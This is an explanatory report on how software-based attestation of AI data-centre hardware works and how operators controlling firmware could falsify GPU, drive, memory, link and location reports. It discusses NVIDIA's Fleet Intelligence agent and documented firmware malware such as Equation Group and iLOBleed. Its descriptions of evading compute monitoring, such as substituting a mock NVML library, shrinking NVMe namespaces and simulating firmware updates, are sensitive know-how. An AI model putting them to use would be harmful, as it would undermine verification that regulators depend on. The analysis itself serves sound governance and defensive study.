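# Software-based attestation of AI compute hardware and its reliability against firmware compromise

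## What does a compute verifier need to know, and who might deceive it?

Attestation of AI compute hardware gives someone at a distance evidence of which chips are in a data centre, how the operator has set them up and what code they run. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. In software-based attestation, the evidence comes from ordinary programs on the inspected machines, without a secret key locked into the hardware. This is cheap and works on equipment that companies already own. But the evidence passes through firmware, the code stored in each device that starts and controls it, so whoever controls the firmware can change the evidence.

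Chip makers and governments have started to ask for evidence of this kind. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that NVIDIA would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free monitoring tool. NVIDIA says that a small program on the server streams readings to a cloud service, and that cryptographic integrity checks are a separate function. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee text of March 2026, which accepts a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional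 leaders had cleared the bill for the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass.

The verifier is the party that wants the evidence, whether a regulator, a chip maker, a customer or a treaty inspector. The prover is the party whose hardware the verifier checks, usually the data-centre operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security and allows from the outset that the prover may be trying to fake proof of its compliance.

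Suppose an operator declares a cluster of 128 servers, each with 8 GPUs and 8 solid-state drives of 30 TB. The cluster has 1,024 GPUs and 1,024 drives, with about 30.7 petabytes of storage. This is small for frontier AI, but regulators already care about clusters of this size. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's conversion of that threshold, which is about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips. If the 1,024 GPUs are H100s and such a company rents all of them, the cluster exceeds the threshold by more than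 a third.

### Five claims about a cluster

The operator's declaration bundles together several claims, and good evidence for one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

Identity is the claim that the GPUs responding to the verifier are the declared ones, for example the 1,024 whose serial numbers appear on an export licence. A serial number sent over a network does not prove this, because any program that has the number can send it.

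Configuration covers how much memory and storage the machines have, how the operator has linked them, and which firmware they run. The links affect what the chips can be used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a rule under which groups of 128 chips have fast connections among themselves and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' queries efficiently, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a large distributed training run. A verifier who relies on that rule has to know about every path out of the group. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that an operator could avoid the direct chip-to-chip links and send data through each server's main processor to reach other AI chips.

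Most export enforcement depends on knowing where chips are. In one proposal, the chip signs replies to servers around the world, and the delay of each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can spoof the location. The test locates the key, so it shows where the chip is only while the key remains on the chip.

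A workload claim describes what the chips did. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives as examples which chips a developer used to train a model and for how long, and whether a cloud provider can show that nobody used its chips for an unreported training run. Measuring activity cannot settle these questions on its own. Even with a perfectly trustworthy power meter, the verifier in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume that the declared computation ran, because the meter alone cannot confirm it.

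Absence is the claim that the operator has no other relevant hardware, which attestation of any kind struggles to establish. Valid responses from 1,024 GPUs give the verifier no information about a 1,025th that it never queried. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain, from the factory onwards, to relying on detecting secret data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator takes the route with the least chance of detection, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Even if the evidence about a declared cluster is flawless, the operator may move the violation to an undeclared one.

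Distributed training makes some of these claims less useful even when they are true. If developers can train one model across many small sites, knowing the wiring and workload of a single site reveals little about the whole job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* predicts that this will mainly weaken workload and configuration checks, and affect location checks less. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of compute that could be combined with others in a large run, and conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Five clusters of 1,024 GPUs would reach that figure.

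### The layers of a server

To identify the GPUs in a server, a monitoring program queries the driver, the operating system software that communicates with them, rather than inspecting the hardware directly. The driver sends a command to the GPU, and firmware on the GPU generates the response. Each layer between the firmware and the monitoring program can pass the response on or replace it.

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it does | What it can alter for the layers above |
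|---|---|---|
| Chip and boot code | Provides the circuits and the first instructions, which the manufacturer often fixes in read-only memory | Everything, including the check on the firmware that loads next |
| Device firmware (GPU, drive, network card) | Starts and controls one device | Names, serial numbers, capacities and activity counters |
| System firmware and BMC | Start the server and manage it | The parts list, sensor readings and the choice of operating system |
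| Operating system and driver | Turn programs' requests into device commands | Which devices a program sees and what they return |
| Monitoring program | Collects the answers and sends them out | The final report |

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that manages the server even when the server is off. It gives the verifier a second way to get an inventory, without going through the operating system. But the BMC also runs firmware, and the same operator administers it. *Platform Firmware Resiliency* lists the BMC among the components whose firmware takes part in start-up and may help verify the system firmware, so corruption in the BMC's firmware can spread beyond the BMC.

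A compromised layer mostly affects the layers above it, but it can also affect those below. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters on a GPU. An operator who wants to hide activity may therefore not need to touch the GPU's firmware.

AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a firmware vendor's guide to US government guidelines, lists management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and GPUs among the parts with security-critical firmware. Each server in the example cluster has 8 GPUs, 8 drives, a BMC and at least one network card, so the cluster has at least 2,304 devices that run their own firmware, not counting the system firmware on each main board. Firmware sits in memory that keeps its contents without power, as NIST's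 *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains, so wiping the operating system will generally leave it in place. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* warns that threats in firmware can evade the usual security tools because firmware runs below the operating system.

Compromised firmware can do more than falsify an inventory. *FAARM* (2025) considers malicious firmware on the small controller inside Arm's Mali GPUs, which could copy data out of protected memory or silently change the results of an AI computation. Mali chips are mostly found in phones and similar devices, so the paper does not demonstrate an attack on a data-centre GPU. But data-centre GPUs also have controllers that run beneath the software that would have to detect the tampering.

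Any chain of firmware checks ends at a root of trust, a component the verifier has to assume behaves correctly because no lower component checks it. Secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with approved code, but Baker and colleagues write that the firmware in effect attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its malicious properties. Where the stakes justify it, they propose taking sample chips apart layer by layer and scanning the memory that holds the earliest start-up code. They still expect ordinary firmware attestation to catch cruder tampering.

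### What counts as attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, describes attestation in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. A device, the "attester", produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. In compute governance, one body, such as a regulator, often fills the last two roles, while the attester is a machine that belongs to the prover. *ASSURED* (2018) defines attestation as a verifier's examination of the internal state of a device that may already be compromised. Under either definition, attestation gives a remote verifier evidence of a device's identity and the code it runs.

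"Software-based attestation" is a more ambiguous term. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, uses it for schemes that don't rely on hardware for attestation. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) uses it more narrowly, for a method that relies on strict time measurements to convince the verifier. An inventory program that reads serial numbers and uploads them could qualify under the broad usage but would not under the narrow one, because nothing in it tests whether the answers come from unmodified code.

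A self-report is a statement about hardware that comes from the machine's own software or firmware, without independent confirmation. Timing-based attestation is a challenge that a device must answer correctly and on time, which is meant to show that it is running unmodified code. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that stops the device from replaying an old answer, and the device has to compute a result from the nonce and its own memory before a deadline. Altered code should need extra steps to hide itself, which would make its answer late.

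Unlike a self-report, this is a real test, but it has demanding conditions. *Remote Attestation* mentions two common assumptions, that the prover's device communicates with no other device during the test and that messages travel over a single network hop. The first assumption fits poorly when the operator has 1,023 other GPUs in the building, since the tested GPU could communicate with them. *ASSURED* considers software-based methods unsuitable for realistic settings such as the internet.

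Hardware-rooted attestation instead uses a key protected in the chip to sign measurements that begin in unchangeable boot code. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of firmware, software or settings that the device records as it starts. The verifier compares it with a reference value, the hash that approved firmware should produce. The verifier still has to trust some hardware and software, which *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) calls the trusted computing base. How large that base can safely be depends on the adversary.

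### Four adversaries

A tenant rents part of the cluster, perhaps 32 of the 128 servers, and may lie about who it is or what it is doing. It controls its own programs, and often its own operating system, but normally not the firmware below. The operator can help the verifier in this case. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud providers can check customers' identities and can likely use data they already hold to tell whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it consumed. They largely cannot check the code or data itself without looking at confidential material. As long as the tenant cannot access the firmware, the operator's software readings are decent evidence about the tenant.

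An outside intruder may alter firmware to stay hidden, steal computing time or corrupt results. Much of the standard advice on firmware security covers how to prevent, detect and recover from such attacks. It assumes that the owner wants clean firmware and will reinstall it and hand over the logs when a reading looks wrong.

An operator with administrator rights and physical access poses a different problem, which is the central one for compute governance. **This operator can install altered firmware without having to break in**, during what looks like routine maintenance, and can restore the approved version before an inspector arrives. It can also rewrite the driver or the monitoring program, swap components, or route the verifier's questions to a different machine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes that the operator controls the workload, number formats, clocks and idle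 states, and that the verifier has only an external meter. The most adversarial case that Monfared and colleagues consider is as severe, because the host and the GPU firmware may be modified, virtualised or colluding.

GPU makers sign their firmware, which limits what the operator can change. A chip that enforces the signature should refuse an altered version unless the operator finds a flaw or a way to switch the check off. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often has an option to disable secure boot. Physical access also gives the operator time to try attacks that an intruder on the network could not. To counter physical attacks, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing AI chips in an enclosure that erases their secret keys when it detects tampering.

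A chip maker or state that controls the design can corrupt the evidence at its source, because the designer normally signs firmware updates, publishes the reference values and states the chip's performance, and could falsify all of these. Whether this adversary matters depends on who is checking whom. NVIDIA is on the verifier's side when a US agency is looking for smuggled NVIDIA chips, but it may not be when a Chinese inspector is checking an American data centre. Baker and colleagues are concerned with a scenario in which designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude under a coordinated government effort. A large share of the security experts they interviewed said that this differed from the threats they usually plan for. In this scenario, even the reference values need a source that both sides accept. One option in their report is for the prover and verifier to create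 the values together, by emulating a compliant start-up on a system that keeps the prover's code confidential.

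## How does software learn which GPUs, drives and links a cluster contains?

A declaration of 1,024 GPUs and 1,024 drives usually starts as the output of an inventory program. The program reads values that manufacturers stored in the components, and each type of component returns them by a different route. How easily someone can falsify an entry depends on who stored the value and on which software handles it afterwards.

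### GPUs

When a program on one of the 128 servers needs a GPU's serial number, it calls a function in the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which comes with the driver. NVML passes the request to the driver, which reads the number from the GPU board, where the manufacturer stored it. NVML then returns the number to the program as ordinary text. NVIDIA's *Struct GPUInfo*, which documents part of one of its software kits, sets aside 30 characters for the serial number, 64 for the model name and 80 for a longer identifier called the UUID. The driver works out the model name largely from identification codes in the chip and its firmware.

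The manufacturer writes the information that identifies a GPU, the GPU's firmware returns it, and both the driver and NVML can replace it. Replacing it in NVML is probably easiest, because NVML is a library file on the server's disk. An administrator can substitute another file that reports eight H100s on a machine with none. Programmers often write mock libraries like this to test software without the hardware.

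Checking one tool's results against another's doesn't help much if both depend on the same library. pkg.go.dev's *gpu* (2026) documents an NVIDIA collector that reads each GPU's model, UUID and memory size through nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on the NVML library. If its output matches that of another NVML-based tool, both may have received the same false data.

### Drives and memory modules

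Most data-centre solid-state drives follow a standard called NVMe. The operating system sends the drive an "identify" command, and the drive's controller, a small processor with its own firmware, replies with a model, a serial number and a capacity. Another command fetches a health log, which includes the controller's own count of the hours the drive has been on. The operating system can't inspect the memory chips behind the controller and has no record of the drive's use in other machines, so it accepts the reported capacity and hours.

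An operator may be able to understate capacity without altering any firmware. NVMe lets an administrator create a "namespace" that covers only part of a drive, and the operating system treats that namespace as a disk. A 30 TB drive with a single 10 TB namespace shows up as a 10 TB disk in a simple inventory. If the operator did this on all 1,024 drives, about 20.5 of the cluster's 30.7 petabytes would be missing from the inventory. A more careful program would also request the controller's total capacity, which many drives report separately, but the controller's firmware supplies that figure too.

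Each module of a server's main memory has a small configuration chip where the manufacturer stores the module's size, speed and serial number. The module has no processor to respond to queries. While the server starts, the system firmware reads the chip, sets up the memory and copies the details into a table that inventory programs read. The firmware can therefore change the reported size. Comparing the table's total with the amount of memory the operating system can use adds little assurance, because the operating system also gets that amount from the system firmware. GPU memory is separate, and software gets its size through the GPU's own driver and firmware.

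### Links

In a typical eight-GPU server, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct chip-to-chip connection, through switch chips called NVSwitches. A program called Fabric Manager configures the switches, and NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* tells operators of Hopper servers with these switches to install a version that matches their driver. The GPUs and switches report which of their ports are active, and the management software uses those reports to map the connections between them.

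Many AI clusters link their servers with InfiniBand, a fast type of network. A program called the subnet manager sends discovery messages outwards from one point in the network. Each network card or switch replies with its identifier and number of ports, and the subnet manager then queries the devices connected to those ports. On Ethernet, devices commonly announce themselves to the devices directly connected to them, and a management program collects the announcements. In both cases, software under the operator's control builds the network map from information supplied by the firmware in the cards and switches.

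This kind of map is better evidence that a link exists than that one doesn't. If a switch leaves an active port out of its reply, the subnet manager won't explore beyond that port. A separate network with its own manager won't appear on the map at all, even if the switches on the first network report their ports accurately. This is a serious problem for a rule that keeps groups of 128 chips apart.

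### The server's own parts list

The verifier's software can instead request the server's parts list from the BMC through the BMC's network port, usually using Redfish, an industry standard for managing servers. The BMC compiles the list from identification chips on the circuit boards, its sensors and, on many servers, information that the system firmware sends it at start-up.

This method would probably expose the substitute NVML file, since the BMC on a server without GPUs should find none. But the BMC may take its memory list from the system firmware, and if that firmware misreports the memory size, the BMC and the operating system will report the same wrong size. Administrators can also often rewrite the server's own serial number, because repair staff need to do this after replacing a main board.

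### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent

Fleet Intelligence, the free tool that NVIDIA plans to require neoclouds outside the United States to use, automates many of these queries. NVIDIA announced its general release on 11 May 2026, and by late November it monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to company figures that Martin reports. A small program on each server, called an agent, sends the results to a cloud service that displays them to the customer.

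The agent runs directly on the server's operating system or in a container (an isolated software package), typically one per GPU server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a GPU reading as passing from the GPU to the driver, then to NVML, then to a program called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), and finally to the agent. For the processor, main memory, disks and network, the agent reads what the operating system reports. DCGM can run elsewhere on the network, and NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists a setting for its address. An operator could presumably point the agent at a false DCGM service without changing the agent's code.

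The agent sends three main types of data. By default, it exports readings such as power, temperature, utilisation and errors every minute, updates the inventory every hour and collects attestation evidence every 24 hours. If every GPU in the example cluster supports attestation, this produces about 184,000 telemetry exports, 3,072 inventory updates and 1,024 pieces of signed GPU evidence a day. The operator can shorten the attestation interval to five minutes. They can also switch off the inventory or attestation entirely, although a verifier who expects regular reports would notice the gap.

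pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026), which documents the agent's inventory code, shows how ordinary some of the sources are. The inventory has fields for the GPUs, processor, memory, disks and network cards, along with software versions and several identifiers. The "machine ID" comes from a text file on the server, and so does the name of the operating system. An administrator can edit both files. The inventory has no field for a map of the whole cluster's wiring, although the agent does monitor NVLink, NVSwitch and InfiniBand. The monitored components that *Configuration* lists do not include the BMC.

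The operator enrols a server using a token, a secret string issued by NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes a check, before enrolment, for a supported GPU, a recent driver and the other software the agent needs. This check runs on the operator's own machine, and a "force" option allows enrolment to continue if it fails. The guide describes no test of whether the program presenting the token is the unmodified agent. A valid token therefore shows that someone with access to the customer's account enrolled the machine, but not that the machine contains, say, eight GPUs.

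NVIDIA first described its GPU monitoring service as opt-in and customer-managed, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The service's agent is open source, so customers can see what data leaves their servers. These choices make sense for a tool that helps customers find failing GPUs, but they also mean that the party under inspection installs and configures the agent and could build an altered version.

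### Which fields have signatures?

Unlike the rest of the inventory, the attestation data includes measurements that the GPU has signed. The agent sends these to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. ("How does attestation rooted in hardware work?" explains the signature checks.) According to pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), each record contains the evidence itself, a certificate, a nonce, the GPU's architecture, a format version, and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is firmware that starts the GPU. The architecture and version numbers in the record are plain text, and on their own they prove no more than the rest of the inventory.

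Passing an attestation check is good evidence that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered a recent challenge, but the check doesn't cover the rest of the server. An agent can send a false list of drives along with a valid GPU signature, and the signature doesn't make the list more credible. It doesn't make the GPU's utilisation figures more credible either, because the agent reads those through DCGM and exports them separately.

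NVIDIA lists Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin as the GPU generations that Fleet Intelligence supports, but it offers attestation only for the last two. Fleet Intelligence therefore monitors Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, without attestation. *Usage* also lists the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations as passing the preliminary check. The launch post says the integrity checks ensure that "every GPU in the fleet has known-good configuration", but this can be true only if the fleet has no GPUs older than Blackwell.

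The restriction seems to come from the fleet service rather than the Hopper chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence*, part of the documentation for the attestation software that the agent uses, describes functions that collect evidence from GPUs "starting in the Hopper generation". NVIDIA may therefore be able to extend the fleet service to Hopper. *RPM Installation* also limits the agent's attestation to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, in which the processor and GPU isolate a workload from the machine's operator. A cluster that uses this mode for privacy would need a different attestation route.

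### How does the service know where a GPU is?

NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location verification for its chips. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) described it as a software option that customers could install. According to an NVIDIA official in a Reuters story that The Standard carried under the same title, the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers to estimate a chip's location, with results comparable to those of other internet-based location services. Blackwell chips would get the feature first, and NVIDIA was examining options for Hopper and Ampere.

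The public guides to the agent describe labels, not this measurement. NVIDIA's older *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that customers group machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, state or country, and assign each machine to a zone themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the agent supplies the label in newer versions, but the operator still chooses it when enrolling the machine. A server can therefore appear under the wrong country if someone types the wrong name.

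The agent's code can also look up which cloud provider owns the server's public internet address. This gives an independent clue, but only about where the connection joins the internet. *Configuration* includes settings for sending traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that may be somewhere else.

Delay would be harder to fake than a label, because an operator can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. But unless the GPU signs the timed reply, the reply could come from a small machine that runs the agent's code and has no GPU. Martin reports that NVIDIA calls Fleet Intelligence a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of customers' products. That claim may rest on unpublished methods, but the public guides give outside parties no way to check it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that NVIDIA does not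 automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

### False reports that took little effort

People have already falsified each of these types of record for money, mostly without skills that would trouble a data-centre operator.

The closest case to compute governance is io.net, a marketplace that pays owners to make their GPUs available for rent. In April 2024 it was dealing with people who had registered GPUs they did not have to collect rewards. Cointelegraph reported that month that attackers had also used exposed user IDs and a flaw in the company's database interface to change device records. Neither method required control of a GPU's firmware. Active connections fell from about 600,000 to 10,000 after io.net tightened its security, but the company attributed much of the fall to genuine machines whose owners had not restarted and updated them, so the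 fall is a poor estimate of the number of fakes. An export-control verifier faces the same kind of false reporting, since a smuggler who has sold 200 GPUs wants the inventory to show that they are still there.

False storage capacity is an old fraud in consumer goods. In August 2022, Vice's technology site Motherboard described a portable drive advertised on Walmart's website as holding 30 TB, the same as each drive in the example cluster. It contained two small memory cards with firmware altered to report the false size, a change within reach of a seller of very cheap gadgets. Signed firmware on a data-centre drive should make the change harder, but the operating system would be no better able to detect it from the capacity field alone.

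The third fraud involved data-centre equipment. In January 2025 the German technology site heise online reported that buyers of supposedly new Seagate hard drives had received used ones. The sellers had reset the standard usage records, which showed almost no hours of operation. Buyers could detect the fraud because a second, more detailed log that Seagate's drives keep still showed between 15,000 and 50,000 hours, or roughly two to six years of continuous use. The drive's own firmware keeps both logs, so a more careful seller might have reset both.

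### What rests on self-report in the example cluster?

If the operator of the 128 servers installs Fleet Intelligence and the verifier has no other evidence, the answer depends heavily on the GPU generation. The table covers the main entries in the operator's declaration, including a few that the agent may not collect.

| Inventory field | Who writes the answer | With H100 GPUs | With Blackwell GPUs |
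|---|---|---|---|
| GPU presence and generation | GPU firmware, through the driver | Self-report | Signed evidence |
| GPU firmware | GPU firmware, through the driver | Self-report | Signed measurement |
| GPU serial number in the inventory | GPU board, through the driver | Self-report | Self-report, unless NVIDIA's records link it to the signing key |
| GPU utilisation, power and temperature | GPU firmware, through the driver | Self-report | Self-report |
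| Drive count, capacity and hours of use | Drive controllers | Self-report | Self-report |
| Main memory | Module makers, through the system firmware | Self-report | Self-report |
| Network cards and links | Card and switch firmware, through management software | Self-report | Self-report |
| Compute zone | The operator | Self-report | Self-report |

With H100s, every row of the inventory is self-reported. With Blackwell GPUs, the verifier can count the different keys used to sign responses and conclude that at least that many genuine GPUs exist somewhere within reach of the agents. This is an improvement for an export-control agency looking for smuggled chips, because an operator who has sold 200 of its 1,024 GPUs can no longer hide the missing ones by editing text. The 1,024 drives, 128 BMCs and at least 128 network cards still provide no signed evidence through this service. These are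 more than half of the cluster's 2,304 or more devices with their own firmware.

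## What can malware in firmware do to these reports?

The argument against relying on self-reports doesn't depend on any particular piece of malware. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The report about a device passes through that device's firmware.
2. Altered firmware can return the answers that approved firmware would return, while behaving differently.
3. The verifier has no other channel to the device.
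4. Therefore a clean report does not distinguish a clean device from a compromised one.

Suppose the verifier initially puts the probability that the operator has altered its drives' firmware at 10%. Call this probability p, and let m be the chance that altered firmware produces a clean report. If unaltered firmware always produces a clean report, the probability of alteration after seeing one is pm / (pm + 1 − p). When m is 1, this equals p, so the verifier's estimate stays at 10%. If three in ten alterations showed up in the report, m would be 0.7 and the probability would fall to about 7%. The verifier doesn't know m, and an operator who wants to deceive it will choose firmware that makes m as high as possible.

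Self-reports can still catch honest mistakes, as well as operators who lack the skill to alter firmware or don't want to risk it. The argument applies to operators who are willing and able to alter firmware, and its strength depends on whether its premises hold for the specific device and check.

Like the inventory reports described earlier, confidential computing reports pass through firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, traced the driver's messages to GSP-RM, the firmware on a small processor inside the GPU. In confidential mode, the driver cannot read the GPU's protected memory directly, so it sends a request and the GPU's processor encrypts and transfers the data.

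### A drive that changes what it stores

In *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor* (2013), Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues tested whether firmware can misbehave while the device appears normal. They used public information and reverse engineering to work out how a commercial hard drive's firmware operated, then wrote an altered version that could replace data from the computer before the drive stored it. The drive's ordinary update mechanism accepted the altered firmware, so malware with administrator rights could have installed it.

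The researchers then looked for signs that a suspicious user might notice. Over 30 runs, the drive wrote an average of 37.57 MB per second with the backdoor and 37.91 without it, a difference of about 0.9%. Changing the cable affected the speed more. They had bypassed the operating system's cache to make any difference easier to see, and with the cache on they couldn't tell the two versions apart.

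On the real drive, the unfinished backdoor could reliably change data as the drive wrote it, but it became unstable when reading several blocks in a row. The team therefore demonstrated remote data theft only on an emulated drive, where they extracted a server's password file in about 40 seconds. The tampering that worked on real hardware is more relevant to attestation, which is meant to check whether a device that looks normal is running the expected code.

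Zaddach and colleagues also describe a risk for hosting companies. Someone could rent a whole server, alter the firmware on its drive and return the server, leaving the next customer with a compromised drive. Tenants who rent virtual machines don't normally have that much access, but those who rent entire physical servers may. So the operator's readings are weaker evidence about those tenants, even if the operator is honest.

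### Malware that survives a clean installation

An inspector who distrusts an operator's software could wipe a server and install a trusted operating system and inventory program, but this would leave the firmware in place. The new program would still depend on responses from the same drive controllers.

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a spy group, active since at least 2001, that had apparently exploited this. The Russian security company recovered two versions of the group's tool for rewriting hard-drive firmware. The older version, apparently from 2010, could reprogram six categories of drive. The 2013 version could reprogram 12, including models from Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. According to Kaspersky, the malware could survive disk formatting and reinstallation of the operating system, and it had access to a hidden storage area inside the drive.

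The hidden area gave spies somewhere to keep data. Under-reporting a drive's size by terabytes is different, but an operator who could write such firmware could presumably also make a 30 TB drive report 10 TB, even to a fresh operating system.

Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told Threatpost that the company had found the tools that installed the altered firmware, but not the firmware itself. *Drive Firmware Security*, a pseudonymous analysis of the older tool by trulycrisp, also notes that the implants have not been described publicly. The case is good evidence that a capable group built and used such a tool, but weaker evidence about what the altered firmware did once it was running. Kaspersky identified more than 500 victims of the group, but only a few victims of the drive tool.

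Experts disagreed about how hard this work is. In a separate commentary, Kaspersky (2015) argued that each drive model is unique, that alternative firmware is very expensive to develop, and that an attacker needs the manufacturer's internal documentation. Zaddach and colleagues thought moderately funded criminals and academic researchers could do it. The two estimates are partly about different jobs, since the Equation tools covered a dozen categories of drive and had to work on other people's machines, while the academic team altered one drive on its own bench.

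A data-centre operator is closer to the academic team. It may own 1,024 drives of a single model and can ruin a few while experimenting. Signed firmware would make the job harder, but Zaddach and colleagues found in 2013 that few storage devices seemed to use signatures. They also point out that checking a signature at load time doesn't prevent changes to the code while it runs.

### Updates that never took place

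Updating the firmware may not remove malware, because the old firmware often handles the update. Attackers exploited this in iLO, the BMC in servers from HP and its successor HPE.

In December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported malware that it had found in iLO firmware and named iLOBleed. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) describes incidents from 2020 onwards in which attackers hid in iLO to keep access when administrators reinstalled the operating system. If an administrator tried to update iLO, the malware simulated the update and displayed the new version number in the web interface and elsewhere. In *DIVD-2021-00039*, a Dutch case file on the malware, Hulshof calls it the first known discovery of its kind in iLO.

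This is the documented case that most resembles a falsified compliance report. A verifier who collected version numbers from these servers could have recorded the latest firmware version for machines that were running old, infected code.

The malware displayed the new version number but kept the old web interface, which HP had redesigned. A person who knew the current design could notice the discrepancy, but a program that read only the version number could not. The attackers also drew attention to themselves by repeatedly wiping the servers' disks, which Amnpardaz considered a blatant mistake. An operator trying to hide GPUs from a regulator has no reason to do anything so visible.

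Most of the technical account comes from Amnpardaz alone. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* presents the discovery as the company's claim and does not identify the attacker. HPE (2022) told customers that the underlying flaw affected only iLO 4, the version in some of its older servers, and that it had issued a fix in 2017.

In a 2022 thread on HPE's customer forum, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit*, a poster who said he worked for Amnpardaz wrote that installing the fix was not enough. Firmware already infected would only simulate the installation, and clean servers were also at risk because they accepted older firmware versions that still had the flaw. The newer iLO 5 had a setting to block such downgrades, but administrators had to switch it on. He also said there was no trusted way at the time to verify a server's firmware. Amnpardaz later released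 an open-source scanner. The downgrade problem is worse for compute governance than it was for HPE's customers, because the operator already has administrator rights and can choose which version to install.

BMC flaws extend beyond old HP servers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and developed nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker "persistent, stealthy access to an entire fleet of devices". This weakens the case for using the BMC's parts list to check the operating system's inventory, because an operator who controls both can make them agree.

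### When does the argument fail?

The argument fails if the verifier has a channel that the firmware doesn't control. Kamluk told Threatpost that software could not detect the Equation group's drive malware. Someone would have to remove the drive and have an expert extract its firmware, and Kamluk thought very few people could then recognise the malicious code.

A verifier with the manufacturer's cooperation has an easier task, because it can compare the extracted code with a reference value without understanding the code. It must still extract all the firmware, which may be stored in more than one place. The drive that Zaddach and colleagues studied kept part of its firmware in a flash chip and the rest on the magnetic disks.

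Inspectors could remove a random sample of drives instead of all of them. If the operator had altered 100 of the cluster's 1,024 drives, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one altered drive. This assumes that the inspectors pick the drives and that the operator cannot swap any before the inspection. If the operator had altered only five drives, a sample of 30 would probably include none of them.

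A verifier can sometimes detect false data because it already knows the right answer. Zaddach and colleagues propose that the operating system keep copies of recently written data and compare a random sample with what the drive returns. A drive that had replaced the data would fail the comparison. But an inventory check is meant to establish facts the verifier doesn't know, such as the drive's true capacity or how long it has been in use. In compute governance, the operating system that would make the comparison also belongs to the operator.

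A physical test can expose a false report. A drive that holds 10 TB but reports 30 TB cannot store 30 TB of random data and return all of it. The test can't catch a 30 TB drive that reports 10 TB, because that drive can easily store 10 TB. Exaggeration is therefore much easier to catch than concealment. Export-control agencies mostly worry about exaggeration, while treaty inspectors mostly worry about concealment.

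Keys protected in the chip can stop altered firmware from giving the approved answer, but only if unchangeable code measures the firmware before it starts and the firmware cannot use the keys to sign whatever it likes. Otherwise, a genuine chip can sign a false statement. Zaddach and colleagues note that their drive always started from read-only boot code, which could serve as a root of trust for checking the rest. They were more sceptical of timing-based attestation for drives, because a drive's delays are hard to predict.

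### Is there malicious firmware in data-centre GPUs?

**There is no publicly documented case of malicious firmware in use in a data-centre GPU.** trulycrisp lists three components in which investigators have found firmware malware in real use: drives, system firmware and BMCs. The public record on data-centre GPUs consists of disclosed vulnerabilities, and laboratory attacks on other kinds of GPU.

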